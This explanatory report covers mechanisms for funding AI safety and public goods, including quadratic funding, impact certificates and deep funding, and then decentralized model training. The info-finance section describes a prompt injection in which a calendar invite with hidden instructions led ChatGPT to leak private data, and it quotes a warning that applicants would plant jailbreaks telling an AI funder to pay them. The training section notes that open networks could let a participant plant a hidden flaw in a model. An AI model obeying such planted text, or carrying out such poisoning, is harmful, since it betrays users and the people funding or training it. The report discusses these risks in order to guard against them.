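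In June Gitcoin described four harms from AI: people lose their skills, stop thinking for themselves, can no longer agree on what is true, and come to depend on a few companies. By July its plan had changed to a platform to help professionals who lose their jobs to AI find work and support in their own cities, according to its update that month. It asked for $1 million for the second half of the year, mostly to build and promote this platform. These harms are serious, but most AI safety researchers work on a rather different problem, which is how to keep powerful AI systems from escaping human control.

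### Rounds that funded safety or defence

The clearest case of quadratic funding for AI safety came from effective altruists, who borrowed the method from crypto. Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, ran a round in August and early September 2024 with $200,000 from an anonymous donor. Participants received $100 to $800 each to donate, depending on how active they had been in effective altruism. A $100,000 pool then matched their donations. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 340 participants and 79 grants. The table shows some of the matching payments.

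| Recipient | What it does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong | $24,628 |
| Act I | Studies groups of AIs and people talking together | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals | Campaigns against factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute | Trains young people to oppose factory farming | $10,071 |
| 80,000 Hours | Gives career advice, much of it on AI | $2,566 |
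| MATS | Trains AI safety researchers | $1,501 |
| PauseAI local communities | Pays volunteers who campaign for a pause | $703 |
| WhiteBox Research | Trains people to study the inside of AI models | $575 |

About $19,000 of the match went to projects specifically about AI safety, based on Manifund's payments and excluding Lightcone Infrastructure and 80,000 Hours. Act I received more than three-quarters of that $19,000. Lightcone Infrastructure, which is separate from Max Tegmark's Lightcone Foundation, supports discussion of AI safety along with much else. The total is still under $44,000 if all of its match is included.

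Two other rounds fit d/acc but were not about AI. In May 2026 a fund for Ethereum security held a round with a matching pool of 637 ether, according to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026). The trading firm Wintermute added $200,000 at the last minute. The round funded cyber defence, though mainly for people who use Ethereum. The other round, held the same year, was a campaign for internet freedom with ten projects, including OONI, which measures internet censorship, and SecureDrop, which lets sources send documents to journalists safely. The crypto organizations Cake Wallet, Zcash Community Grants, Logos and Octant supplied the first matching funds.

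*GG23 — AI ImpactQF & Regen Coordination* (Bryant and Aiyeloja, 2025) describes a Gitcoin round that distributed $96,000 to 50 projects, mostly environmental ones. The "AI" in the round's name refers to two models that helped score the applicants, not to the subject of the projects.

Kevin Owocki, who co-founded Gitcoin, admitted in April 2026 that nobody had built a system for funding d/acc, which he called "a banner without an army". In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) argued that somebody had to check whether each project would work, whether it could support itself financially, and whether it would stay defensive if it succeeded. The last check matters because, for example, a program that detects fake videos could help someone make better fakes. He concludes, in line with Gitcoin's interests, that a single body should organize this vetting and that nobody else is in a position to do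 it.

### Does the method suit AI safety?

Buterin acknowledges a common complaint that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest. In *d/acc*, he writes that projects must campaign heavily, and that the money goes to applications people see and not to the software underneath them. AI safety has plenty of such background work. For example, a tool for examining a model's internal computations may help hundreds of researchers, but most donors will never have heard of it.

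The Manifund round gives mixed evidence on how well a crowd can choose research. MATS, one of the best-known training programmes in the field, received a tenth as much as Act I, and forum and animal charities did better than nearly all the safety research. But Manifund had asked people to support projects that had helped them personally, so the round didn't test their ability to choose research. Donors may also have skipped MATS because they expected larger funders to support it. And the participants were mostly giving away money they couldn't keep, so their gifts are weak evidence of how much of their own money they would have given.

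Some donors evaluated the projects carefully. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, Arepo (2024) describes spending a couple of evenings with a partner deciding how to divide $600 and taking notes on most of the projects. Arepo thought the round revealed a lot of untapped wisdom in the community. But that is too little time to judge whether a new technique for detecting deception in AI models will still work on more capable ones, and even specialists disagree about such questions. The formula adds up what donors believe a project is worth, so if they share a mistake, adding more donors increases its effect on funding.

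Another problem is that the proof assumes selfish donors, while many people who give to AI safety are trying to help everybody. If a hundred people each value a project at what it is worth to all hundred, the formula counts the same benefit a hundred times. Buterin and colleagues observed that ordinary donations already work when people's interests coincide perfectly. But preventing a catastrophe would also benefit billions of people who take no part in the round, and the formula counts their benefit only if a donor cares about it. The first error leads to too much funding and the second to too little, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

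Open competition is especially awkward for research that could do harm if published. For example, a team that discovers a model can help design a dangerous virus might want money to find out which safeguards stop it, but would have to explain the discovery to hundreds of strangers to win their support. Letting people pay to reduce a project's match wouldn't solve this, because objectors would need to know the dangerous details and might spread them by objecting. Manifund was inclined to reject such negative votes, partly because they could cause drama.

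### Crowds and committees

Expert committees can read sensitive proposals in private and question the applicants. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, has helped raise £27 million for alignment research. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries entered the first round. The institute shortlisted 101, asked for full proposals, and announced 60 grants after expert review. This process tests projects much more rigorously than asking donors which ones they like, and it distributes far more money than Manifund's round did. But OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. A company can also give money to a crowd-funded round, but it has less chance to influence who receives it.

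The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money, asks several experts, called Recommenders, to estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Software turns these estimates into proposed grants. The fund thus gets directly from experts the information that quadratic funding is meant to infer from donors' gifts. In 2025, applicants who won a small early grant were guaranteed consideration by three groups of Recommenders, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The total for each organization combined the three groups' recommendations with an average across Recommenders. The fund also began promising to match outside donations to some recipients, which gives ordinary donors a little influence over an expert process.

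Using several experts reduces the damage from one person's blind spot, but somebody still chooses the experts. Manifund worried that a few grantmakers, including this fund, make most of the decisions in effective altruism and lose local knowledge in the process. Buterin raises his general objection to central authorities, that they may abuse their power or get things wrong. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* compares a good funding process to an election, whose result people generally accept even when their candidate loses. It also says that committees can't cope with very large numbers of applicants or frequent payments.

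The formula treats every admitted project the same way, but people still make many of the important choices. Buterin and colleagues expected an administrator to decide which projects could take part, since few philanthropists would match gifts to just any project. Organizers also choose the identity checks, the cap on each project and the discount for coordinated giving. Manifund gave long-standing members of its movement more money to allocate than newcomers. A round like this is more open than a committee because anyone can recalculate the result and see which rule produced it, but biased admission rules would still bias the result.

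The case for quadratic funding is strongest for small grants. Manifund's round paid $64 to an AI safety reading group and $56 to a YouTube channel on AI governance. Paying an expert to review either one would have cost more than the grant, and the reading group's attendees knew better than any committee whether it was useful. For a large technical project, expert review costs little compared with funding the wrong work. Organizers could also have experts remove dangerous or hopeless proposals before a crowd divides the money. Gitcoin did something similar in 2024, when it let elected reviewers decide which projects were eligible. Buterin has since turned to methods that pay for results or use AI to extend a small jury's judgement.

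## Retroactive funding, impact certificates and deep funding

Retroactive funding means paying for work after its results are known. In 2021 Buterin proposed it with the developers of Optimism, a network that runs on top of Ethereum and processes transactions more cheaply. Their principle was that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." For example, a donor could wait three years and compare what two teams working on detecting deception in AI models had produced, rather than guess in advance which team's plan would work.

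But the teams need money during those three years. A promise of later rewards is just a prize, as Scott Alexander points out in *Impact Markets*, and it doesn't help people who can't afford to start.

### How an impact certificate works

An impact certificate is a tradable claim on the credit, and any later reward, for a piece of beneficial work. It lets investors pay for the work now and collect the reward later. In an example from Alexander, a team wants $50,000 to lobby for an animal rights law in Norway, and a funder turns it down because he expects the lobbying to fail. Two investors disagree, and each pays $25,000 for half the certificate. The law passes, and an animal charity decides it would have paid up to $75,000 for such a law. It buys the certificate at that price, so each investor gets $37,500. If the lobbying had failed, the investors would have lost everything and the charity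 would have paid nothing.

Funders have to pay more for a success than they would have given as a grant, because investors also lose money on failures. Suppose an AI safety conference has an even chance of succeeding and a funder would give it $20,000 in advance. Manifund, which runs a marketplace for certificates, reasons that the certificate should be worth $40,000 if the conference succeeds. The funder spends the same on average either way. Investors break even if half of such projects succeed, so they profit only by finding projects that are better than funders think.

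Denis Drescher, who helped build another marketplace, thinks certificates would let charitable funding grow. If one project in ten succeeds, a funder who buys only successes has a tenth as much work. Investors can also come from many countries and professions, and may know promising people the funder has never met.

### Optimism's rounds

Optimism runs the largest experiment in retroactive funding, and it does so without investors or certificates. The original proposal included a smart contract that would buy a project's tokens at a guaranteed minimum price, according to Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding*. Optimism instead pays projects directly in its own token, OP, and selected community members called badgeholders vote on who gets it. The first four rounds distributed more than $100 million, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism’s Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman,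 Talmon and colleagues, 2026). That is well above Gitcoin's total for all its grants.

Buterin praised the transparency of Optimism's first retroactive funding round in *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021). But according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, the round's 24 voters couldn't distinguish large contributions from small ones. Optimism has changed the rules in every round since.

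| Round | Scale | How people voted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 200 projects | Set an amount for each project | Voters had little guidance and improvised |
| 3 | 643 projects, over 100 voters | Set an amount for each project they chose to review | Voters were overwhelmed, and projects campaigned for votes |
| 4 | 10 million OP to 230 projects, 108 voters | Chose which of 16 measurements should count | The measurements missed quality and momentum |
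| 5 | 8 million OP to 79 projects | Judged 20 to 30 projects in one category | The best projects got too little |

Reputation mattered most in the third round. A project needed 17 votes to receive any funding, and projects near that threshold campaigned for votes. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3 learnings reflections* acknowledges that some applications got much less attention than others because voters chose which ones to read. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024) counts 21,813 votes, an average of about 34 per project, but a little-known project could easily get fewer than 17.

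In the fifth round, projects could get more money by splitting up. Many voters gave 1 or 2% of the money to anyone who had done something useful, and hesitated to give any project more than 10%. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of the analysis group Open Source Observer, estimated from memory that a large project might get 3 to 5% as one entry but a total of 5 to 10% as five smaller ones. Optimism also compared experts' choices with those of other voters in that round, and about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts' choices after seeing both.

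Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much. It also says there is no data yet showing that retroactive funding gets better results than other methods. Optimism's voters had a fairly easy task, because they were judging software for Optimism and Ethereum and could often count how many people used it.

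### Hypercerts and the first Manifund trial

Hypercerts are an open standard for recording impact certificates as tokens on a blockchain. Each token records who did the work, what they did and when, and what rights the owner has. Owners can divide a token and sell the parts. A public record makes it easier to notice when somebody sells the same work twice, but it can't show that the work was good.

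Devansh Mehta used hypercerts to build a market in investigative journalism in India. He entered the project in a 2023 trial in which Alexander and Manifund promised at least $20,000 for successful projects related to forecasting. Four of the five judges gave it a low value. The fifth, a top-ranked forecaster, valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The organizers used the median, $1,000. Alexander felt they had failed Mehta, because the project was unfinished and the judges still had to predict how it would turn out. He offered to wait and pay up to $10,000 if it succeeded, or nothing if it didn't.

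Alexander reports in *Impact market mini grants results* that the other investors had uneven results. One paid $300 for the whole certificate for a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. The teacher expected 10 students and got 60, and the investor received $7,500. Only three of the 18 projects made money for their investors, two of them because the organizers chose to pay more than the judges' median.

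Investors spent $33,220 in total, and the organizers paid out about $31,000. Some of that went to founders who had kept shares in their own projects. Two of them received about $4,300, so investors as a group got back at most 81 cents on the dollar.

The investors also backed projects the judges didn't much want. They put the most money, $8,000, into subsidizing bets on a prediction market, but the judges thought they had learned little from it. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, because its founder had priced it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000. With an ordinary grant, he could have asked for what it cost to build. Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. In its review of 2023, Manifund gave its certificate programme seven.

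### Certificates and AI safety

Manifund also tried certificates on Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest. *Open Philanthropy*, a repost of an article by Alexander, gives the example of a writer who thinks she has a 10% chance of winning the $50,000 first prize, so her claim to it is worth $5,000 to her. Someone who puts her chance at 20% should value the claim at $10,000, so both would be happy to trade at $7,500. But few writers entered through Manifund, and none of them won.

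In 2024 Manifund opened a larger market for proposals that had been turned down for Alexander's grants. Five funders agreed to consider buying the certificates later, among them the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support AI safety. To avoid US securities rules, Manifund paid investors only in credit that they had to give to charity.

Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, according to Manifund (2024). Roughly a third of this came from one donor, who gave 24 volunteers money to invest after the market attracted less interest than Manifund had hoped. Some volunteers found the system extremely confusing, and some disliked the idea of seeking a profit from charity.

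Alexander had promised to judge finished projects by the same standard as new applications. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he decided that this was "meaningless/underspecified" because only finished projects have a record. In October 2025, a year and a half after the market opened, he wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that he still hadn't evaluated the certificates.

By the summer of 2026 Manifund had concluded that its small trials "didn't pan out". People who can judge early projects are scarce, and certificates are too complicated to be worth using for small sums. In *What happened to impact markets*, one of its founders recalls that nobody signed up for a session he offered on the subject at a conference whose speakers included several early supporters of the idea. He now recommends that many charitable founders start companies instead, so that early backers can own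 ordinary shares and large donors can reward good work by buying those shares at a higher price. However, most AI safety groups are nonprofits and have no shares to sell.

He still thinks certificates could work on a large scale. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) illustrates this with Timaeus, an AI safety research group that raised about $600,000 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it would merge into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund credits a fifth of that, $32 million, to Timaeus. This is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so the $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million.

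Nobody owned or sold such certificates, and the result depends heavily on the share credited to Timaeus. If that share were half, roughly Timaeus's share of the founding team, the return would be 133-fold. The calculation also measures how much money Timaeus later attracted, not whether its research has made AI safer, so it is better evidence that Manifund's grantmakers can predict what a larger funder will like.

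### Rewards cannot fall below zero

The main objection to certificates is that investors share in a project's benefits but not in the harm it does. Suppose a project costs $3,000 and has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 30 units of harm. A funder has promised $1,000 for each unit of good.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on society | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | +10 units | +$7,000 |
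| Failure | 50% | −30 units | −$3,000 |
| Average | | −10 units | +$2,000 |

The investor should expect to make $2,000 from a project that everybody expects to do harm, because a certificate for a project that ends in disaster is worth nothing, the same as one for a project that had no effect.

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022, crediting Ryan Carey as probably the first to notice the problem. The post warned especially about work on existential risks, where a well-meant project can publish dangerous information, run a dangerous experiment or intensify the race between AI labs. It added that a certificate's price depends on the buyer willing to pay the most, so even if ten careful funders refuse to reward a reckless project, investors will still back it if they expect an eleventh to pay.

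Ordinary grantmaking has some of this weakness, since a project needs only one willing donor, but certificates add the chance of a large profit. They may also attract the wrong projects. Manifund's 2024 market consisted of proposals that Alexander had rejected. Most were probably harmless, but a proposal that experienced funders had rejected as dangerous would have ended up in the same market.

A funding market could also reward progress in AI itself. One argument in *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, another forum discussion, is that most AI progress consists of knowledge and software that anyone can use. These are public goods with quick, visible benefits, so a funding market would tend to pay for them generously, even though the harm might come years later.

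### Proposed remedies

Funders could refuse to pay more for a project than its expected value at the start. The project in the example had an expected value of −10 units, so it would earn nothing even if it succeeded. This removes the incentive to take such gambles, provided every buyer follows the rule and judges the original risk correctly. But people who know that a gamble paid off tend to underestimate how risky it was. In AI safety, people may disagree about whether a project was a good idea even after seeing the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have both succeeded as companies, but people in the field still argue about whether they should have been founded.

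A forum commenter suggested that participants put down a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project did harm. In the example, any deposit above $4,000 would turn the investor's expected profit into a loss. Penalizing harm at the same rate as good is rewarded would require a deposit of $30,000, ten times the cost of the project. Few small teams could raise that much, and large deposits would also discourage risky projects that are worth trying. A rival marketplace could attract investors by asking for no deposit.

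Insurance would spread the cost. An insurer that had to pay $30,000 if the project failed would charge at least $15,000, which is more than the $5,000 reward the investor can expect, so nobody would back the project. The insurer would estimate the risk, and a trusted board would have to assess only the harm that happened. But teams would have to buy the policy at the start, when many don't yet plan to sell a certificate. Like legal liability, insurance also could not cover the worst catastrophes.

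Betting against harmful projects doesn't help. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of a $1 million reward, its certificate is worth $100,000 to an investor, and anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

Drescher and two colleagues, who were running a marketplace when the objection appeared, said they had spent nine months thinking almost entirely about such risks. They replied that anyone with money and a following can already reward reckless work, and that prize contests have existed for a long time without routinely causing disasters. They also doubted that investors would put much money into a project that the main funders did not want to reward. As safeguards, they were ready to approve each certificate, limit its value, restrict resale and shut down the site if necessary.

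These safeguards require somebody in charge. The forum post's main concern was decentralized markets, which many blockchain developers want to build and which no accountable person can close. A smart contract can take a deposit that somebody has already locked up, but it can't recover damages beyond that deposit.

None of the trials was large enough to test the danger. Manifund struggled to find investors, and people have little reason to gamble in a market with so few. At the scale where Manifund hopes certificates will be useful, the incentive to gamble would become serious and reviewing every project would be much harder.

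### How would anyone know that safety research worked?

Certificates also depend on someone being able to recognize success. Alexander tried to value the Maryland course. If it ran for three years and 5% of the students became committed to effective altruism, that would be nine people. Perhaps four wouldn't have joined otherwise, and if one of those gave away a tenth of a lifetime's income and another did valuable work, the course might be worth $100,000. He and the other judges distrusted this reasoning enough to settle on $7,500.

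AI safety groups report similar results. In a progress report on Manifund's site, AI Safety Tokyo counted 100 people who had attended at least two hours of its seminars since 2023 and 52 who had come more than once. It also listed two international conferences. A buyer would still have to guess how many of those people will do useful research and whether they would have done it anyway.

Technical research is easier to judge when it has a narrow aim. A funder can check whether a tool for examining models works and how many researchers use it. It is much harder to say whether the tool made a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe happens, the research may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Manifund's founder jokes that the final buyer of impact will probably be God or an aligned superintelligence, which would mean a long wait before investors are paid.

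### Deep funding

Deep funding applies retroactive judgement to software that few voters have heard of. Buterin proposed it after seeing donors favour visible projects for years. In one funding round its developers cite, an analytics website received as much as Protocol Guild, which represents the maintainers of Ethereum's core software.

The system starts with a graph showing which projects depend on which others. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, which is a share of the credit, and the weights for a project's direct dependencies add up to 1. Each project also has an originality score, the share of credit it deserves for its own work. For example, the Brave browser might score 0.2 because it is built on Google's Chromium, while the programming language Solidity might score 0.8.

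Suppose Ethereum has $100,000 to give and Solidity's weight is 0.1. Solidity gets $10,000, keeps $8,000 and passes $2,000 on to its dependencies. A library that deserves half the credit among those dependencies gets $1,000 without having to apply or campaign.

No jury could set thousands of weights by hand. Jurors are therefore asked about one pair of projects at a time, and say which is more valuable and by what factor. Developers build competing AI models that propose a weight for every link in the graph, and the organizers score each model on how closely it matches the jurors. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, specify squared error on a logarithmic scale for the contest. For each comparison of project A with project B,

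error = (ln(A's weight ÷ B's weight) − ln(juror's ratio))²

The model with the lowest total error sets the weights for the whole graph, including the many links that no juror looked at. For example, if a juror says A is worth four times as much as B and a model gives A twice B's weight, the error is about 0.48. Overestimating the ratio by a factor of two would give the same error, because the formula uses a logarithm.

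Squaring gives extreme opinions a lot of influence. If a juror says A is worth 1,000 times as much as B and the model rates them equally, the squared error is about 48, as much as a hundred of the smaller misses combined. The developers therefore also use the Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size. With its threshold set at 1, the extreme juror has as much influence as about 27 of the smaller misses.

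### What the contests found

Buterin gave $250,000 for the first round. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding*, $170,000 was for the projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for models with published code. The trial collected 611 votes from 51 jurors, as kronosapiens (2025) reports in *Deepfunding jury analysis*.

The jurors disagreed a great deal. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* includes an entry that scored 45 projects to fit 374 comparisons as closely as possible, then converted the scores into weights that add up to 1. The average squared error of the fit was still 4.22, which, assuming natural logarithms, means a typical miss by a factor of about eight. Because the scores were chosen to fit these same comparisons, the error mostly reflects jurors contradicting one another.

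This matches Optimism's experience. Deep funding narrows the jurors' task by showing them two projects at a time, but they must still judge how much better one is than the other, which Optimism's voters did badly. In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez, who competed in the contest, puts the reliability of jurors first among the open problems.

The next round covered 98 projects, which make 4,753 possible pairs. Its organizers planned to distribute $350,000 according to the weights and offered a $10,000 prize pool for models. They also changed the scoring. Early entrants in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* worked with the Huber loss, while a later entrant describes a simpler score that adds up the differences between a model's weights and the jury's. With so few votes, a model can win by predicting the tastes of a small jury, which may not be the same as finding the most useful software.

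Some developers had entered several models, hoping one would do well by luck. Yeung and colleagues responded by adding a prediction market on the weights, where a token price of 3 cents means traders expect the jury to give a project 3% of the credit. Jurors check only some of the projects, and traders don't know which, so they have a reason to price all of them carefully. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so submitting many guesses is expensive.

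Deep funding could in principle divide money among AI safety papers, since researchers also build on one another's work. But a program can usually read software's dependencies from its code, while a researcher may get an important idea from a conversation. Because no weight can be negative, a paper that helped people build dangerous AI would at worst receive nothing, and would probably be paid if many later papers relied on it.

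### Info finance

In September 2025 Buterin warned against the much simpler approach of letting one AI system read all the applications and divide the money. His warning came after Eito Miyamura, a co-founder of the company EdisonWatch, showed that a calendar invitation with hidden instructions could trick ChatGPT into revealing a user's private data. If an AI allocates funding, Buterin wrote, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever it might read them. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules.

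Buterin recommended an approach he calls info finance, according to Richardson's *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative* (2025). Anyone may enter a model in an open market or check a model's decisions, and a human jury evaluates the results. An applicant who finds a trick that works on one model may fail with the others. People who build or bet on models also have a financial reason to look for and report such tricks. Deep funding is an early version of this design.

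Info finance is safer than relying on one model if the models in the market differ. But many developers build on the same few frontier models, and a jailbreak that works on one of those might work on most of the market. The jury is then the main protection, and it needs to reach its own conclusions. *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes how, in the 98-project round, the person who built the jurors' voting site also developed an AI model to suggest weights to them. Such suggestions save jurors time, but a juror who simply accepts them is no longer checking the AI.

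## Training AI models across the internet

Info finance works best with many independent models, but training a good one is so expensive that a few companies make nearly all of them. Some crypto developers hope to change this through decentralized training, in which computers in many places train one model together over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimated that start-ups pursuing it had raised about $145 million. By March 2026 a network that anyone with suitable hardware could join had trained a model roughly as good as one Meta released in 2023. If such networks catch up with the frontier labs, governments will find it harder to control AI by watching large data centres.

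### Why training usually happens in one place

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it predicts the next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, chips process huge amounts of text in batches. After each batch, they calculate how slightly changing each parameter would have improved the predictions.

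Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers give each of many chips a copy of the model and a different part of each batch of training data. The chips have to combine their changes before the next batch, or the copies will drift apart. They may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

Special cables inside a data centre can carry 3.2 terabits a second between machines. When the company Prime Intellect trained a model across three continents, its connections carried between 0.5 and 4 gigabits a second, roughly a thousand times less, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) how long it would take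 to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over typical home connections in the ordinary way. Each exchange of data between machines would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo works

The usual solution is to exchange changes much less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the best-known method, DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the text. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, often several hundred, using an ordinary training algorithm called the "inner optimizer". It then sends only the net change in its parameters. A second algorithm, the "outer optimizer", merges the changes from all the sites into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

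Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 1.10 at one site and 1.06 at another. The sites send +0.10 and +0.06, which average +0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.08. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses the changes from earlier rounds, so it may raise the parameter above 1.08 if the parameter has been rising for some time. Douillard, Feng and colleagues also tried plain averaging in *DiLoCo* (2023), and it worked poorly.

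In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model predicted text slightly better than one trained with the same amount of computing but with an exchange at every step. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50.

These were tiny models, and training becomes less efficient as more sites are added. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. By a rough extrapolation, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

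### How much communication it saves

The amount of data each site has to send is

data sent = number of exchanges × number of parameters × bytes per change

Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters is trained for 100 steps over a 500-megabit-per-second connection. The change to each parameter normally takes four bytes, but rounding it to one of 256 values cuts that to one byte.

| Method | Exchanges | Data sent | Time to send it |
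|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 100 | 4,000 gigabytes | 18 hours |
| DiLoCo, 100 local steps | 1 | 40 gigabytes | 11 minutes |
| DiLoCo with one-byte changes | 1 | 10 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes |

The last method sends 400 times less data than the first. Prime Intellect used these settings for its first large model, INTELLECT-1. The 100 steps took 38 minutes, and the exchange then typically took under two minutes within the United States and about eight minutes across three continents.

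Later projects compress the changes much further. Covenant AI, the company behind the Templar network, divides most of them into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each change sent needs 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Sites keep a record of what they left out and add most of it to the next round, so small changes still count eventually. With 30 local steps between exchanges, the total reduction in data sent is more than 4,000-fold.

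### The main pretraining runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in late 2024. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the hardware, and up to 14 machines worked at once, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Machines could join or leave during training, although when four out of 12 dropped out together, the team had to restart from a saved copy of the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%. Two of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, which had trained on as much text, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1 showed that training across the internet worked for a model of its size, but it performed about as well as models released nearly two years earlier.

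Nous Research used its Psyche network to train a larger model, Consilience. The training method exchanges changes to the model at every step, but it sends the largest changes first and saves the small ones until they add up. Both projects chose who could take part.

Templar runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for AI work, and let anyone join. Its first model had a billion parameters, according to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), and a separate project on Bittensor had produced models with up to 14 billion. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes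 to the model.

When a training network is open to strangers, some might send junk or copy somebody else's work to collect the tokens. Templar's software assigns each participant specific text to train on. A validator then applies a sample of the submitted changes to the model and measures whether its predictions improve. If a participant's changes help more with random text than with the assigned text, the participant probably didn't do the assigned work and gets a negative score. The software also scales down unusually large changes so that no one participant can dominate a round. These checks kept the training on course, but they measure only how well the model predicts text, so a participant could try to plant a hidden flaw by sending changes that also improve the predictions.

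The scores in the table come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models in the same way. Developers split text into word fragments for training. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either test.

| Model | Parameters | Word fragments | Where it trained | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
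| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, approved participants | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet, approved participants | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, open to anyone | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6% | 84.3% |

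Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, and it scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in the comparison. But the testers had built a rival model, and they tested a version from Consilience's first run, before the project had ended. Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B after training on about half as much text. That is an achievement for a network of strangers, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Covenant-72B the kind of model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 (Clark, in *ImportAI 449*).

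Anyone who joined also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few individuals can afford. Each participant needs that much hardware because DiLoCo requires every site to hold a complete copy of the model. The company Pluralis instead splits the model so that each machine holds only some of its layers. It has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way on volunteers' machines. The machines must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, but they spend a smaller share of their time waiting as models grow, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data they must send and quadruples the computing they do.

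### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model tries many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. This kind of training is well suited to the internet because much of the work is generating answers, which machines can do without communicating with each other.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 across the internet in 2025. The run had 18 contributors soon after its launch, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 409*, and more than 800 machines eventually took part. The machines could use a version of the model that was a few steps out of date, so they didn't have to wait for the latest one. Those that generated answers did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes several checks on the answers from untrusted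 machines, including whether the machines had done the computation properly.

INTELLECT-2 got most of its ability from QwQ-32B, the existing 32-billion-parameter model it started from. The further training may even have made the model worse. Kryś and colleagues cite a later test in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do less well than QwQ-32B, though they say the cause could be a wider problem with reinforcement learning research. Prime Intellect went back to centralized training for its next model, INTELLECT-3.

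### How far behind the frontier it is

Researchers estimate the computing that goes into pretraining as

arithmetic operations = 6 × parameters × word fragments

For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³. The next table compares this with other models and with the levels at which some rules would apply. Most of the figures come from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

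| Model or rule | Operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | An eighth |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | |
| Ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 2 times |
| Safety tests under the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 21 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 times |
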